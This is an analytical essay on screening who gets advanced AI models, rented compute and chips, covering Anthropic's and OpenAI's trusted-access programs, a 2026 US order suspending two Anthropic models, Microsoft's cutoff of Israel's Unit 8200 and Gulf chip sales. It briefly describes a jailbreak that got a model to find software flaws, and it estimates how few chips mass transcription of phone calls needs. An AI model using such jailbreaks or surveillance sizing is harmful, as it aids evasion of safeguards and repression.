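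On June 2 Anthropic announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. It declined to name them, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported. The countries included Canada, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times source quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

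Anthropic has published two criteria. A member must meet Anthropic's security requirements, and an attack on the member's code must be potentially catastrophic. For most members, Anthropic estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In the rule for weighing harm against benefit, the second criterion measures B, the good that access would do. The security requirements affect p, the chance of misuse, mainly by making it harder for someone else to steal the access. Anthropic has not published how it judges a member's ties or past conduct.

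OpenAI's program is open to many more applicants. The current version, Daybreak, has two approved tiers, Blue and Red. Individual adults, companies and governments can apply for Blue. Red, which allows advanced security testing, is for approved businesses, and its newest specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. OpenAI says it weighs verification of identity and trust, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity in general. Buying a contract does not guarantee admission, and members may not resell access or build it into products for their own customers. OpenAI's description does not include the number of members or countries.

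The ban on resale matters because approval covers only the organization that OpenAI examined. The other danger is theft, since an approved account is worth much more to a thief than an ordinary one. OpenAI therefore requires strong login protection, and its *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* lists hardware security keys among the things individual members should check.

### The order of June 12, 2026

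Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that block most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer filters, went to a small number of Glasswing members. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying it needed a license before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and threatening civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known US export control on a particular AI model.

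The ban extended to foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the notice at roughly 90 minutes, but the shutdown took longer. Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that he logged his access every minute or so and lost it at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

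Lutnick gave no specific reason in the letter, but press reports point to two concerns. One was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, which had joined Glasswing in early June. American officials alleged that SK Telecom had ties to China, and the White House asked Anthropic to cut it off. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that Anthropic did so at once and that nobody threatened export controls at that stage.

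The other concern was a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had got Fable 5 to find software flaws by asking it to read a codebase and fix it, and Amazon told the White House. Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) separately raised similar worries. Sources disagree about which concern mattered more. WIRED's sources, quoted in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, suggested that the jailbreak compounded the first concern.

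Anthropic called the order disproportionate. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws were minor and already known. It argued that no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

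Later tests gave Anthropic more support. In one case Fable 5 had found a flaw and also written code to exploit it, but every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but about 100 security professionals signed an open letter that called such models "quite good" at this work but "not uniquely good", and asked the government to lift the controls.

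The government's best defense is that it had to decide quickly about a three-day-old model with exceptional hacking ability underneath its filters. Weaker models can reproduce what the Amazon researchers found, which shows that their example was harmless but does not rule out a worse one. Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, without finding one.

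On June 18 four members of Congress asked Lutnick to provide his evidence and say whether he had followed the consultation process the law requires, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". A source told Reuters that these were more than 100 companies and institutions, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*. Lutnick withdrew the order on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

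Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding. The company also promised the government that it would look for security risks, work on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the license requirement back but did not say what would trigger this. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. The Amazon finding would presumably get a low score for added ability.

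### What nationality could and could not sort

Americans can use a jailbreak just as well as foreigners can, so the ban was poorly suited to the Amazon problem. SK Telecom had already lost its access.

Nationality is a poor guide to which users are dangerous. Suppose a model has 100 million users, of whom 70 million are foreign and 1,000 are dangerous. If foreigners are no more likely to be dangerous than Americans, banning foreigners removes 700 dangerous users and cuts off 100,000 people for each one. If foreigners are five times as likely to be dangerous, the ban removes about 920 and still cuts off 76,000 people for each. Those ratios are very high, though a government might accept them if the harm were grave enough.

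The order was also hard to carry out. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export rules treat permanent residents as Americans but treat foreign students in the United States as foreign. A developer cannot tell them apart by an internet address or an ordinary driver's license, which is one of the documents Anthropic accepts. Many people also use a model through software that their employer or another company has built on it, so the developer may never deal with them directly. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to identify which of their staff and systems could reach the two models.

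By June 26 the government had stopped using nationality to decide who could use Mythos 5 and was approving organizations instead. Anthropic and the approved organizations could let their foreign employees use the model. This was closer to how Glasswing already worked, except that the first approvals went to organizations in the United States. Anthropic was still negotiating over its foreign partners when the order ended.

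Approving organizations is also difficult, as the case of SK Telecom shows. The carrier earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. It would pass an ownership test like Anthropic's, because its parent, SK Group, is Korean. Officials were worried about SK Group's large interests in Chinese chips and energy. But SK hynix, a chip maker in the same group, got Mythos access in the same expansion, and Tom's Hardware reported no objection to it. SK Telecom denied having ties to China. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the carrier itself had a bad record or was suspect only because of its corporate group.

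### Whether access is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter. According to Lawfare, such a letter tells one company that it needs a license for certain exports, and it takes effect immediately without public comment. Just Security notes that BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

A model on Anthropic's servers is a stranger case because the customer receives only its answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order broke with BIS's long-standing advice on remote access. Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence in listed countries such as China and Russia, but he applied it to Canadians. BIS once controlled the weights of some closed models under the AI Diffusion Rule, but it had stopped enforcing that rule by June 2026.

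Commerce might argue that giving customers access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because they can distill it. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak, because the export rules let companies show a program's compiled code to foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. A developer whose rivals have collected 16 million of its model's answers may see distillation as more than a theoretical risk.

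Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The government lifted the order a week later, so a court probably has little left to decide. BIS's November rule on rented compute does not settle the point either, because it formally controls chips.

### Executive Order 14409 and the government's part in choosing recipients

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up a voluntary arrangement with developers. The steps are:

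1. Officials test models' hacking ability with a classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building will count.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those early partners together.

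The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such models for defense. It expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

Developers have had less choice in practice than the word "voluntary" implies. Wingrove and Metz report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model gets approval from Trump admin* that on the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI, at the administration's request, limited the preview of its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had approved. In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that members of both Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval under a program called Gold Eagle. Her article relied on a CNBC report with two anonymous sources, and the White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

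Both accounts may be accurate. No rule requires a developer to submit its list of partners, but every developer has seen the government cut off worldwide access to a competitor's product in one evening, which is why Spencer Fane's lawyers call the framework coercive in practice.

One advantage of government selection is that intelligence agencies may know things about a foreign telecom company that no developer could find in a registry. But the government has not published the criteria it uses to approve partners, and a refused organization has no known way to appeal. Officials have also paid attention to only one kind of danger. The benchmark in Executive Order 14409 measures hacking ability, so a model that excels only at reading large numbers of intercepted messages would not be covered, and the order would give the government no role in deciding which police forces may use it.

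## When the customer is a government

A defense ministry rents cloud servers in its own name, so the provider knows who the customer is from the first meeting and can usually learn a good deal about its past. But the provider doesn't know which office will use the service, or for what. The remaining safeguards are the terms of the contract, the provider's ability to see what the customer does, and the provider's willingness to withdraw.

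Sight and willingness fit into the earlier rule for weighing harm against benefit. Let d be the chance that the provider notices misuse, w the chance that it then acts, and s the share of the harm that acting prevents:

remaining harm = H × (1 − d × w × s)

In the earlier illustration, a chip seller could accept buyers with up to a 25% chance of misuse, and a cloud provider that prevented half the harm by cutting off misusers could accept up to 40%. The 40% limit assumed that the provider always notices misuse and always acts. If it notices only half the time and acts on only half of what it notices, the limit drops to about 28%, and renting is hardly safer than selling. The formula leaves out contract terms, which give the provider a right to act and may deter a customer that expects to get caught.

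### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 collects signals intelligence for the Israeli military. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) describes the unit as long involved in mass surveillance, so its record was publicly known. The Israeli Ministry of Defense was formally an ordinary Microsoft customer. It bought software, storage on Microsoft's Azure cloud and AI services such as translation, under standard terms that prohibit using them for mass surveillance of civilians.

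In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported, using internal Microsoft data, that the Israeli military's use of the company's cloud and AI products had risen sharply after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Several Azure subscriptions belonged to Unit 8200. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, the AP also reported that the military used Azure to compile intercepted calls and texts, then checked them against its own AI systems for targeting airstrikes.

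**The first review.** In May, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of an internal review and of further fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken the terms of service.

Microsoft admitted in the same statement that it can't see what customers do with its software on their own machines. It also couldn't see the government cloud that Israel buys from other companies, so the reviews covered neither. The company added that militaries usually run surveillance on their own software or a defense contractor's, which may be right, but that software still needs somewhere to store its recordings.

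On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 had been using Microsoft's Azure since 2022 to store recordings of phone calls between Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit had turned to Microsoft because its own servers could not hold an entire population's calls. Intelligence sources said officers had used the stored calls to prepare airstrikes, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). Leaked documents showed 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data stored in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200.

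If the Dutch data had all been audio at 128 kilobits per second, a common rate for sound files, it would have come to about 200 million hours, or roughly 36 hours for every Palestinian in the two territories.

Nine days after the report, Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultant. On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions, including some storage and AI services.

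The reviewers did not look at the recordings. Smith explains in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that this was out of respect for customers' privacy, and that the review relied instead on Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. He thanks the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get.

Microsoft probably had most of those business records in May too, but by August the reviewers also had a named unit, a country, a type of data and a start date to check against them. Billing records can help confirm an allegation like that, but they are a poor way to discover the misuse in the first place, because 11,500 terabytes of phone calls look much like 11,500 terabytes of satellite images on an invoice. The d in the formula depended on journalists and their sources, and it took them about three years.

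Microsoft could have started with an easier question, whether the customer has the power to monitor people. The 2024 American proposal on foreign security forces would have used that test, and a signals intelligence unit plainly meets it. The answer wouldn't have settled whether to sell, but it would have identified a few subscriptions for closer attention.

### What the cutoff changed

Fabian reports in *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services* that, according to Israeli military officials, Unit 8200 had backed up its data before losing access. Fifty days passed between the Guardian's report and Smith's announcement. Copying 11,500 terabytes in that time takes a steady 21 gigabits per second, which is not much for a large data center. The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move the calls to Amazon Web Services (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

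An Israeli security official told the AP that the cutoff did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Officials have an incentive to say this, but the backup makes the claim believable.

Microsoft would not confirm to the AP that the unit was 8200 or explain how it would stop the military from moving the work to one of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Hossam Nasr, one of more than a dozen Microsoft workers who were fired or arrested after protests, called the decision an unprecedented win but pointed out that most of the contract was intact. Access Now complains in *Microsoft come clean about your ties to the Israeli military* that outsiders still don't know which services Microsoft suspended and which it left running.

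In May 2026 the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, was leaving after an internal investigation into whether the local office had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft temporarily put its French office in charge of the Israeli one.

The company's closing report, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, does not mention Haimovich. It states that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September and that the ministry had had a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. It also announces five changes:

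- a better review before Microsoft signs national security contracts;
- a closer look at how it manages security clearances in some countries outside the United States;
- periodic reviews of its policies as projects and political conditions change;
- more guidance for employees on acceptable use;
- a channel through which employees can report concerns, anonymously if they like.

The item on clearances may matter most, because an engineer with a foreign security clearance may know exactly what a military customer is doing and be forbidden by law to tell headquarters. Microsoft does not say that this happened in Israel, but the Guardian reported that investigators asked whether Israeli employees felt torn between the company and the military. The best evidence of use comes from inside the data center, and it may be hardest to get when the customer is an intelligence agency.

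Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* reports that in December Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well its human rights checks work.

The ministry is expected to renew its main Microsoft contracts on a smaller scale at the end of 2026, and it has already moved some of its cloud systems to Amazon and Google, according to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties*. Those two companies hold the contracts for Nimbus, Israel's government cloud program. According to The Decoder, they agreed to build data centers in Israel to keep government and security data out of foreign regulators' reach. The ministry, which had apparently broken Microsoft's terms, has moved work to providers that European regulators will find harder to examine.

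Microsoft's decision may still have been worthwhile. The company stopped contributing to something its own terms prohibit, and other suppliers now know that a large American company will cut off part of a close ally's military. But the surveillance may have continued much as before, and s, the share of harm prevented, was probably small.

### Chips for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

A chip maker has no subscription it can cancel, so any assurances have to come before delivery. The main buyers in the Gulf are two state-backed AI companies. G42, in Abu Dhabi, is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

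Both states have documented records that a screener would want to consider:

| | Repression | Military use | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Citizen Lab listed it among states with a history of using spyware against civil society | UN experts in 2024 found credible the allegations that it armed a paramilitary force in Sudan, which it denies | US Commerce Department staff warned that easing controls could help China |
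| Saudi Arabia | Same Citizen Lab listing; Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018 | Its air war in Yemen, the subject of the British court cases | Worries about Chinese access, with less public evidence |

Politico reported the staff warning in July 2026, and Mail.ru's *Politico* summarizes the report in Russian. The year before, Commerce employees had advised against loosening controls on the UAE, which they regarded as the main route by which sensitive American technology leaked out of the Middle East. They wrote that G42 relied on poorly secured systems that third parties could access and used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions. Some executives at G42's partner companies had worked for Chinese technology firms or invested in them. Senior officials reportedly disregarded the warning. It gives grounds for suspicion but does not establish that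 any chip was diverted.

#### What the United States approved

| Date | Recipient | Quantity | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or the equivalent | Security and reporting requirements |
| November 2025 | Humain | The same | The same |
| July 2026 | UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No stated limit | No license needed |
| July 2026 | G42 and its cloud division, Core42 | No stated limit | No license needed until April 6, 2027 |
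| July 2026 | Eight US companies and their subsidiaries in the UAE | No stated limit | No license needed |

The first two rows come from the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Its wording left some doubt about whether the companies had to share the 35,000 chips, but *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) confirms that each could buy that many. At 54,000 TPP per chip, one company's allowance is 1.89 billion TPP, equal to about 119,000 H100s, or 157 times the amount a foreign data center can rent to Chinese companies before it needs a license.

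The buyers want far more chips than the approvals allow. Hancock's *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (2026) reports that Humain said on the day of the approvals that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so its allowance covered about 6% of that number. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a further project of about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of those megawatts would serve an unnamed American customer.

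Abu Dhabi's plans are larger. G42 is building a one-gigawatt computing cluster called Stargate UAE with several American companies. The cluster is the first part of a five-gigawatt campus.

#### What the buyers had to promise

The Commerce Department called its security and reporting requirements "rigorous" and said BIS would monitor compliance, but did not publish them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which favors the sales, presents publishing them as a policy option. BIS published its conditions for selling slower chips to China two months after Commerce's statement, so outsiders know more about what a Chinese buyer of H200s must promise than about what Humain must promise.

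The requirements probably resemble the usual ones. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), American officials have been attaching customer checks like those in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule to individual deals. The law firm also warns exporters not to rely on boilerplate clauses and self-certifications, which can't outweigh other signs of a violation. That advice applies at least as well when the customer is the national security adviser's company.

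The July rule changed the UAE's position again. BIS normally attaches conditions to a license, and G42 no longer needs one, so it isn't clear what restrictions apply to the chips G42 buys now. The Federal Register notice preserves the rules on prohibited end uses and users, which should include the November 2026 limit on renting compute to Chinese companies. According to the notice, BIS also keeps an export control officer in the country. BIS expected the rule to reduce license applications by about 50 a year, which would also give it fewer chances to ask questions.

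The approval does not extend to other state-owned companies or to contractors of government agencies. This guards against chips spreading through the Emirati state sector, but it doesn't prevent their use for repression, because the agencies most likely to surveil or detain people are part of the government and may buy freely.

If G42 and Core42 fail to "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they will have to apply to keep their status. The rule doesn't define the phrase, and the clause has puzzled export lawyers. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) lists several possible meanings, from registering in an American state to selling a majority stake. It also lists three possible motives for Washington: to keep a way out if problems arise, to have something to bargain with, or to obtain a share of the company. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become American,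 with mostly American investors, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

If G42 became an American company, it would be easier to prosecute. It would also have to hand over data to US police with a warrant, wherever the data was stored, which would ruin its pitch to governments that want computing beyond the reach of American law. The change would not affect chips that the UAE's ministries buy for themselves.

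#### What anyone can check

The chips are the easiest part to verify. Nvidia puts 72 GB300s in a rack, so 35,000 would fill about 490 racks, which an inspector could count in a day or two if they were all in one place. A location signal could later confirm that they had stayed there.

Use is much harder to check. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that Humain's cloud already handles government work across Saudi Arabia. That work may involve hospital records, or it may be for the interior ministry. Humain presumably knows which agencies hold accounts, but BIS would have to ask, and a Saudi company would then have to tell the US government what a Saudi security service was doing. The Commerce Department does not appear to have published findings on either company's compliance.

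### Conditional supply and its critics

Supporters start from the rivalry with China. The Middle East Institute argues that leadership in AI depends on total computing power, so the United States should add to its own by building with partners abroad. The Gulf states have money and energy, and some of the new capacity will serve American customers. If Washington refused them, they could buy from Huawei, leaving American officials with no say over the data centers. Under conditional supply, expiry dates such as April 2027 give Washington regular chances to reconsider. The buyers also need each new generation of chips, which gives them a reason to comply.

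This is a strong argument about diversion, because if G42 resold chips to China, it would risk its supply for the next decade to make a one-time profit. The deals may also bring closer checks. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that after the change of leadership at Nvidia, he expects the company to honor its Gulf contracts but give more attention to compliance and end-use checks.

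Critics doubt that the United States would ever use its leverage. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran alongside American forces in 2026, and officials told reporters that this was why the White House agreed to ease the controls. The UAE also hosts American military bases, has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and owns stakes in leading American AI companies. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of a Trump family cryptocurrency company. Democrats call this a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. Whatever the motives, a government that depends this much on its customer is unlikely to use its leverage. The State Department's handling of Israeli units under the Leahy laws suggests that a rule may go unenforced when enforcing it would offend a close partner.

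The critics' other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the conditions American officials have described in public cover China, chip security and weapons uses, but not how the UAE or Saudi Arabia treats the people who live there. Even under a perfectly enforced agreement, a security service could use some of the chips to read dissidents' messages. Supporters could reply that Gulf governments would get surveillance tools anyway. They probably would, since analyzing text for a few thousand suspects takes a tiny fraction of 35,000 chips. That makes refusing approval look futile, but it also means that the number of chips approved has little effect on the risk of repression.

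### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

The US government is a customer that can do much more to American suppliers than cancel a contract. In July 2025 Anthropic and three other US companies won Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's Claude models were already running on classified networks, where analysts and planners reportedly used them for intelligence, operations and cyber work.

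While negotiating with the department, Anthropic asked for two exceptions to what it could do with Claude. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, set out the company's reasons:

- It thought today's models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human decision, and believed that using them this way would endanger both soldiers and civilians.
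- It regarded mass domestic surveillance of Americans as a violation of fundamental rights.

The first is a claim about how well the product works, and Anthropic might drop it if the model improved. The second is a moral and legal claim that would hold however good the model became, but it is worded so narrowly that it would not cover a system like Unit 8200's for storing the calls of a foreign population.

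According to press reports at the time, the Defense Department wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with up to six months to phase it out. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic.

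Congress wrote the supply-chain laws mainly with sabotage in mind, such as a foreign adversary hiding a flaw in equipment. Using them against an American company over contract terms was a new step. The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts:

| Statute | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Title 10, section 3252 | Federal district court in California | On August 27 the judge struck down the designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, ruling that the department had violated the company's constitutional rights and the law on agency procedure |
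| Title 41, section 4713 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | On September 25 the court upheld the designation |

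## Why general-purpose systems are harder to screen by expected use

Pegasus breaks into phones, so anyone screening a buyer already knows what the buyer will do with it and only has to ask whose phones the buyer will target. AI chips, rented compute and language models have no such built-in use. The Defense Department wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and that one model could have served many such purposes. A buyer's record still helps a screener judge the buyer, but it is a much poorer guide to what the buyer will do with a product that has so many uses. The difficulty has five causes, and screeners can address some of them.

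### Honest and dishonest buyers declare the same purpose

Nearly every screening procedure includes a question about what the goods are for. When a product is specialized, a false answer can be detected because the specifications have to match the stated use. A dairy that ordered missile gyroscopes, for example, would raise suspicion. AI servers have many uses, so a dairy could plausibly order them to plan its deliveries, and a secret police force could just as plausibly claim to want them for processing pension claims.

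Bayes' rule gives the value of such an answer:

odds of misuse after the declaration = odds before × (share of misusers who would declare it ÷ share of honest buyers who would declare it)

In the earlier illustrative group of 1,000 buyers, 200 would misuse the item. If 95% of both misusers and honest buyers declare a civilian purpose, that group includes 190 misusers and 760 honest buyers. The risk among them is 190 ÷ 950, or 20%, the same as before, so the seller learns nothing from the declaration. If misusers are slightly more careless and only 90% of them declare a civilian purpose, compared with 99% of honest buyers, the risk falls only to 18.5%.

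A declaration can also be true but omit something important. Microsoft told reporters that its work with Unit 8200 was about cybersecurity and that the unit had tested the security of Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The unit may well have run those tests, but it also reportedly stored millions of phone calls on Azure.

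The best argument for asking buyers to declare their intended use is that a declaration does more than help predict misuse. A false declaration gives prosecutors grounds for a charge and a cloud provider a reason to cancel service, and a detailed one gives the seller something to check. For example, the seller could ask for the software the buyer will run, the staff who will run it and a contact at each agency that will use it, then call those contacts. Suppose 200 of 1,000 buyers are misusers, and 90% of honest buyers and 45% of misusers pass these checks. Then 90 of the 810 buyers who pass are misusers, so the risk falls from 20% to about 11%. That improvement comes from the phone calls, however, and a misuser with a genuine civilian project can pass them all.

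### Some harmful uses need few chips

The chip rules focus mainly on large quantities, which makes sense if the worry is that someone will train a frontier model. Repression can take far fewer chips. Transcribing a population's phone calls so that police can search them is a good test of this, because researchers have published how fast the software runs.

Israeli sources told +972 Magazine that Unit 8200's goal was to store "a million calls an hour." If the average call lasts three minutes, which is an assumption, that makes 50,000 hours of speech every hour. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, timed speech recognition models on a single Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020. OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 Turbo, whose weights anyone can download, ran at 200 times real time, so one chip gets through 200 hours of speech in an hour:

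50,000 ÷ 200 = 250 chips

An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so the 250 chips total about 1.25 million TPP, equivalent to about 80 H100s. That is roughly a tenth of the 12 million TPP at which the November 2026 rule on rented compute begins to apply.

A whole country talks more than that. Turkey is a convenient example only because its telecoms regulator publishes totals. BTK's *İletişim Hizmetleri İstatistikleri, Haziran 2026* (2026) gives 71.8 billion minutes of mobile calls and 1.3 billion minutes of landline calls for the first three months of 2026, in a country with 85.9 million mobile subscriptions. Averaged over 90 days, this is about 564,000 hours of speech every hour. The answer then depends heavily on which model does the work:

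| Model and type of recording | Hours of speech per chip-hour | A100s for a million calls an hour | A100s for Turkey's call volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Parakeet v3, short English clips | 3,330 | 15 | 169 |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo, short English clips | 200 | 250 | 2,820 |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo, long English recordings | 148 | 338 | 3,811 |
| Whisper Large v3, long English recordings | 68.6 | 729 | 8,222 |
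| Meta Omnilingual 7B v2, short clips in five other languages | 21.2 | 2,358 | 26,606 |

The 12 million TPP threshold equals about 2,400 A100s. Transcribing a million calls an hour takes fewer than that with every model in the table, though only just with the slowest. Turkey's volume exceeds the threshold with every model except Parakeet, which doesn't cover Turkish. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) lists its 25 languages, all European, while Meta's slow model covers more than 1,600. Mass transcription therefore takes the fewest chips in languages that already have a fast model. A government could pay someone to train a fast model for a language that lacks one. Nvidia pre-trained Parakeet v3 on 128 A100s, about 5% of the threshold, although it started from a partly trained model.

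These figures assume that the chips run at full capacity, that each call is one recording with both voices on it, and that calls recorded at midday can be transcribed at night. They also assume that the chips transcribe phone calls as fast as the audiobooks, meetings and speeches in the benchmark. Accuracy would probably be worse on phone calls. Whisper Large v3 Turbo got about 8% of the words wrong even on the English benchmark, and a bad line or a strong dialect would increase the errors. Such errors do less harm to police searching for keywords than to a person they arrest because of a misheard word.

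Searching the transcripts takes few additional chips. A three-minute call is about 450 words, or 600 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), so a million calls an hour produce about 167,000 tokens a second. If one chip reads 5,000 tokens a second, which is also an assumption, about 33 chips are enough.

Quantity is a reasonable test for training. For repression, the 2024 American proposal's question about police powers works better because it applies to orders of any size. Defenders of quantity limits can answer that the limits weren't designed to stop wiretapping. But Egan and Heim's reason for not worrying about a few chips in China doesn't apply to a government with no AI chips, which might start a wiretapping program with its first 250.

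### Use can change after the sale

Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022. An official who approved a sale that year was judging what the chips could do with the software of 2022, but the same chips can now run open-weight models released in 2026. Downloading a new model takes hours and needs nobody's permission. The approval in effect covered any software written for the chips for as long as they worked.

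Control of a buyer can also change. If a buyer has an 8% chance each year of coming under a government or owner that the screener would have refused, the chance of that happening within four years is 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28%.

A buyer can also find more uses for what it has without a change in leadership. Unit 8200 was using the same service before and after the war began in October 2023, but an intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that the unit became more enthusiastic about storing calls from Gaza after that date, because the army now expected to control Gaza for a long time, as it does the West Bank.

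Supporters of conditional supply would say that a seller decides more than once, because licenses expire and buyers keep needing new chips. The argument is good for frontier training but weak for the transcription program, which could run on chips from 2020 until they broke.

### Harmless work frees chips for harmful work

A hypothetical government has 400 AI chips. It uses 300 for tax records and weather forecasts and 100 to read intercepted messages. A foreign supplier sells it 300 more on condition that they do only tax and weather work. The government keeps the condition, as monthly inspections confirm, but it moves its old 300 tax and weather chips to reading intercepts, so it now has four times as much surveillance capacity as before.

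A customer can use supplied chips for permitted work and move its own chips to prohibited work. Checks on the supplied chips can't detect this, because those chips are used only as permitted. This was one reason Heim and Egan wanted reports on small rentals by Chinese customers. The Leahy laws have the same weakness, since giving radios to a battalion with a clean record saves the army money that it can spend on a battalion barred from aid. Microsoft's partial cutoff may have had it too, because any ordinary work the Israeli military keeps on Azure frees capacity on its own servers.

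Selling chips for harmless work frees a buyer's other chips for harmful work only if the buyer would have done the harmless work anyway. If a government had no weather forecasting before it bought chips for that purpose, the sale frees nothing. If half of the declared work was already running on its own machines, a sale of 300 chips frees 150. Screeners can ask what the buyer was already running, which is easier to verify than its intentions because existing systems leave contracts and electricity bills. The buyer may also be short of something other than chips. A security service with plenty of processors but only three competent engineers gains little from more processors.

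The objection that a sale frees up resources for repression would, if applied consistently, rule out selling a repressive state anything useful, even wheat. Most people would not go that far, so the freed resources have to count as one drawback among others. They deserve the most weight when the buyer already has many chips and uses many of them for repression.

### Refused buyers have other suppliers

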